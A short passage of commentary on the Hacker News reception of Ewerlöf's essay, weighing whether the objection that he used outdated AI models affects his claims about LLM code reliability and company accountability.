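The essay reached second place on Hacker News and had drawn 476 comments by 29 September. Ewerlöf called the response overwhelmingly positive, which he thought unusual for the site. One objection there was that he seemed not to have used recent tools, as jb55 suspected of Blow. Ewerlöf's four years of building with AI don't rule this out, because he could still be a few models behind. If the objection is right, it weakens his claim that LLMs still can't reliably make code do what it is supposed to do, because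 newer models might be able to. It doesn't affect his argument about accountability, because a company that sells a faulty program is responsible for it whichever model wrote the code.
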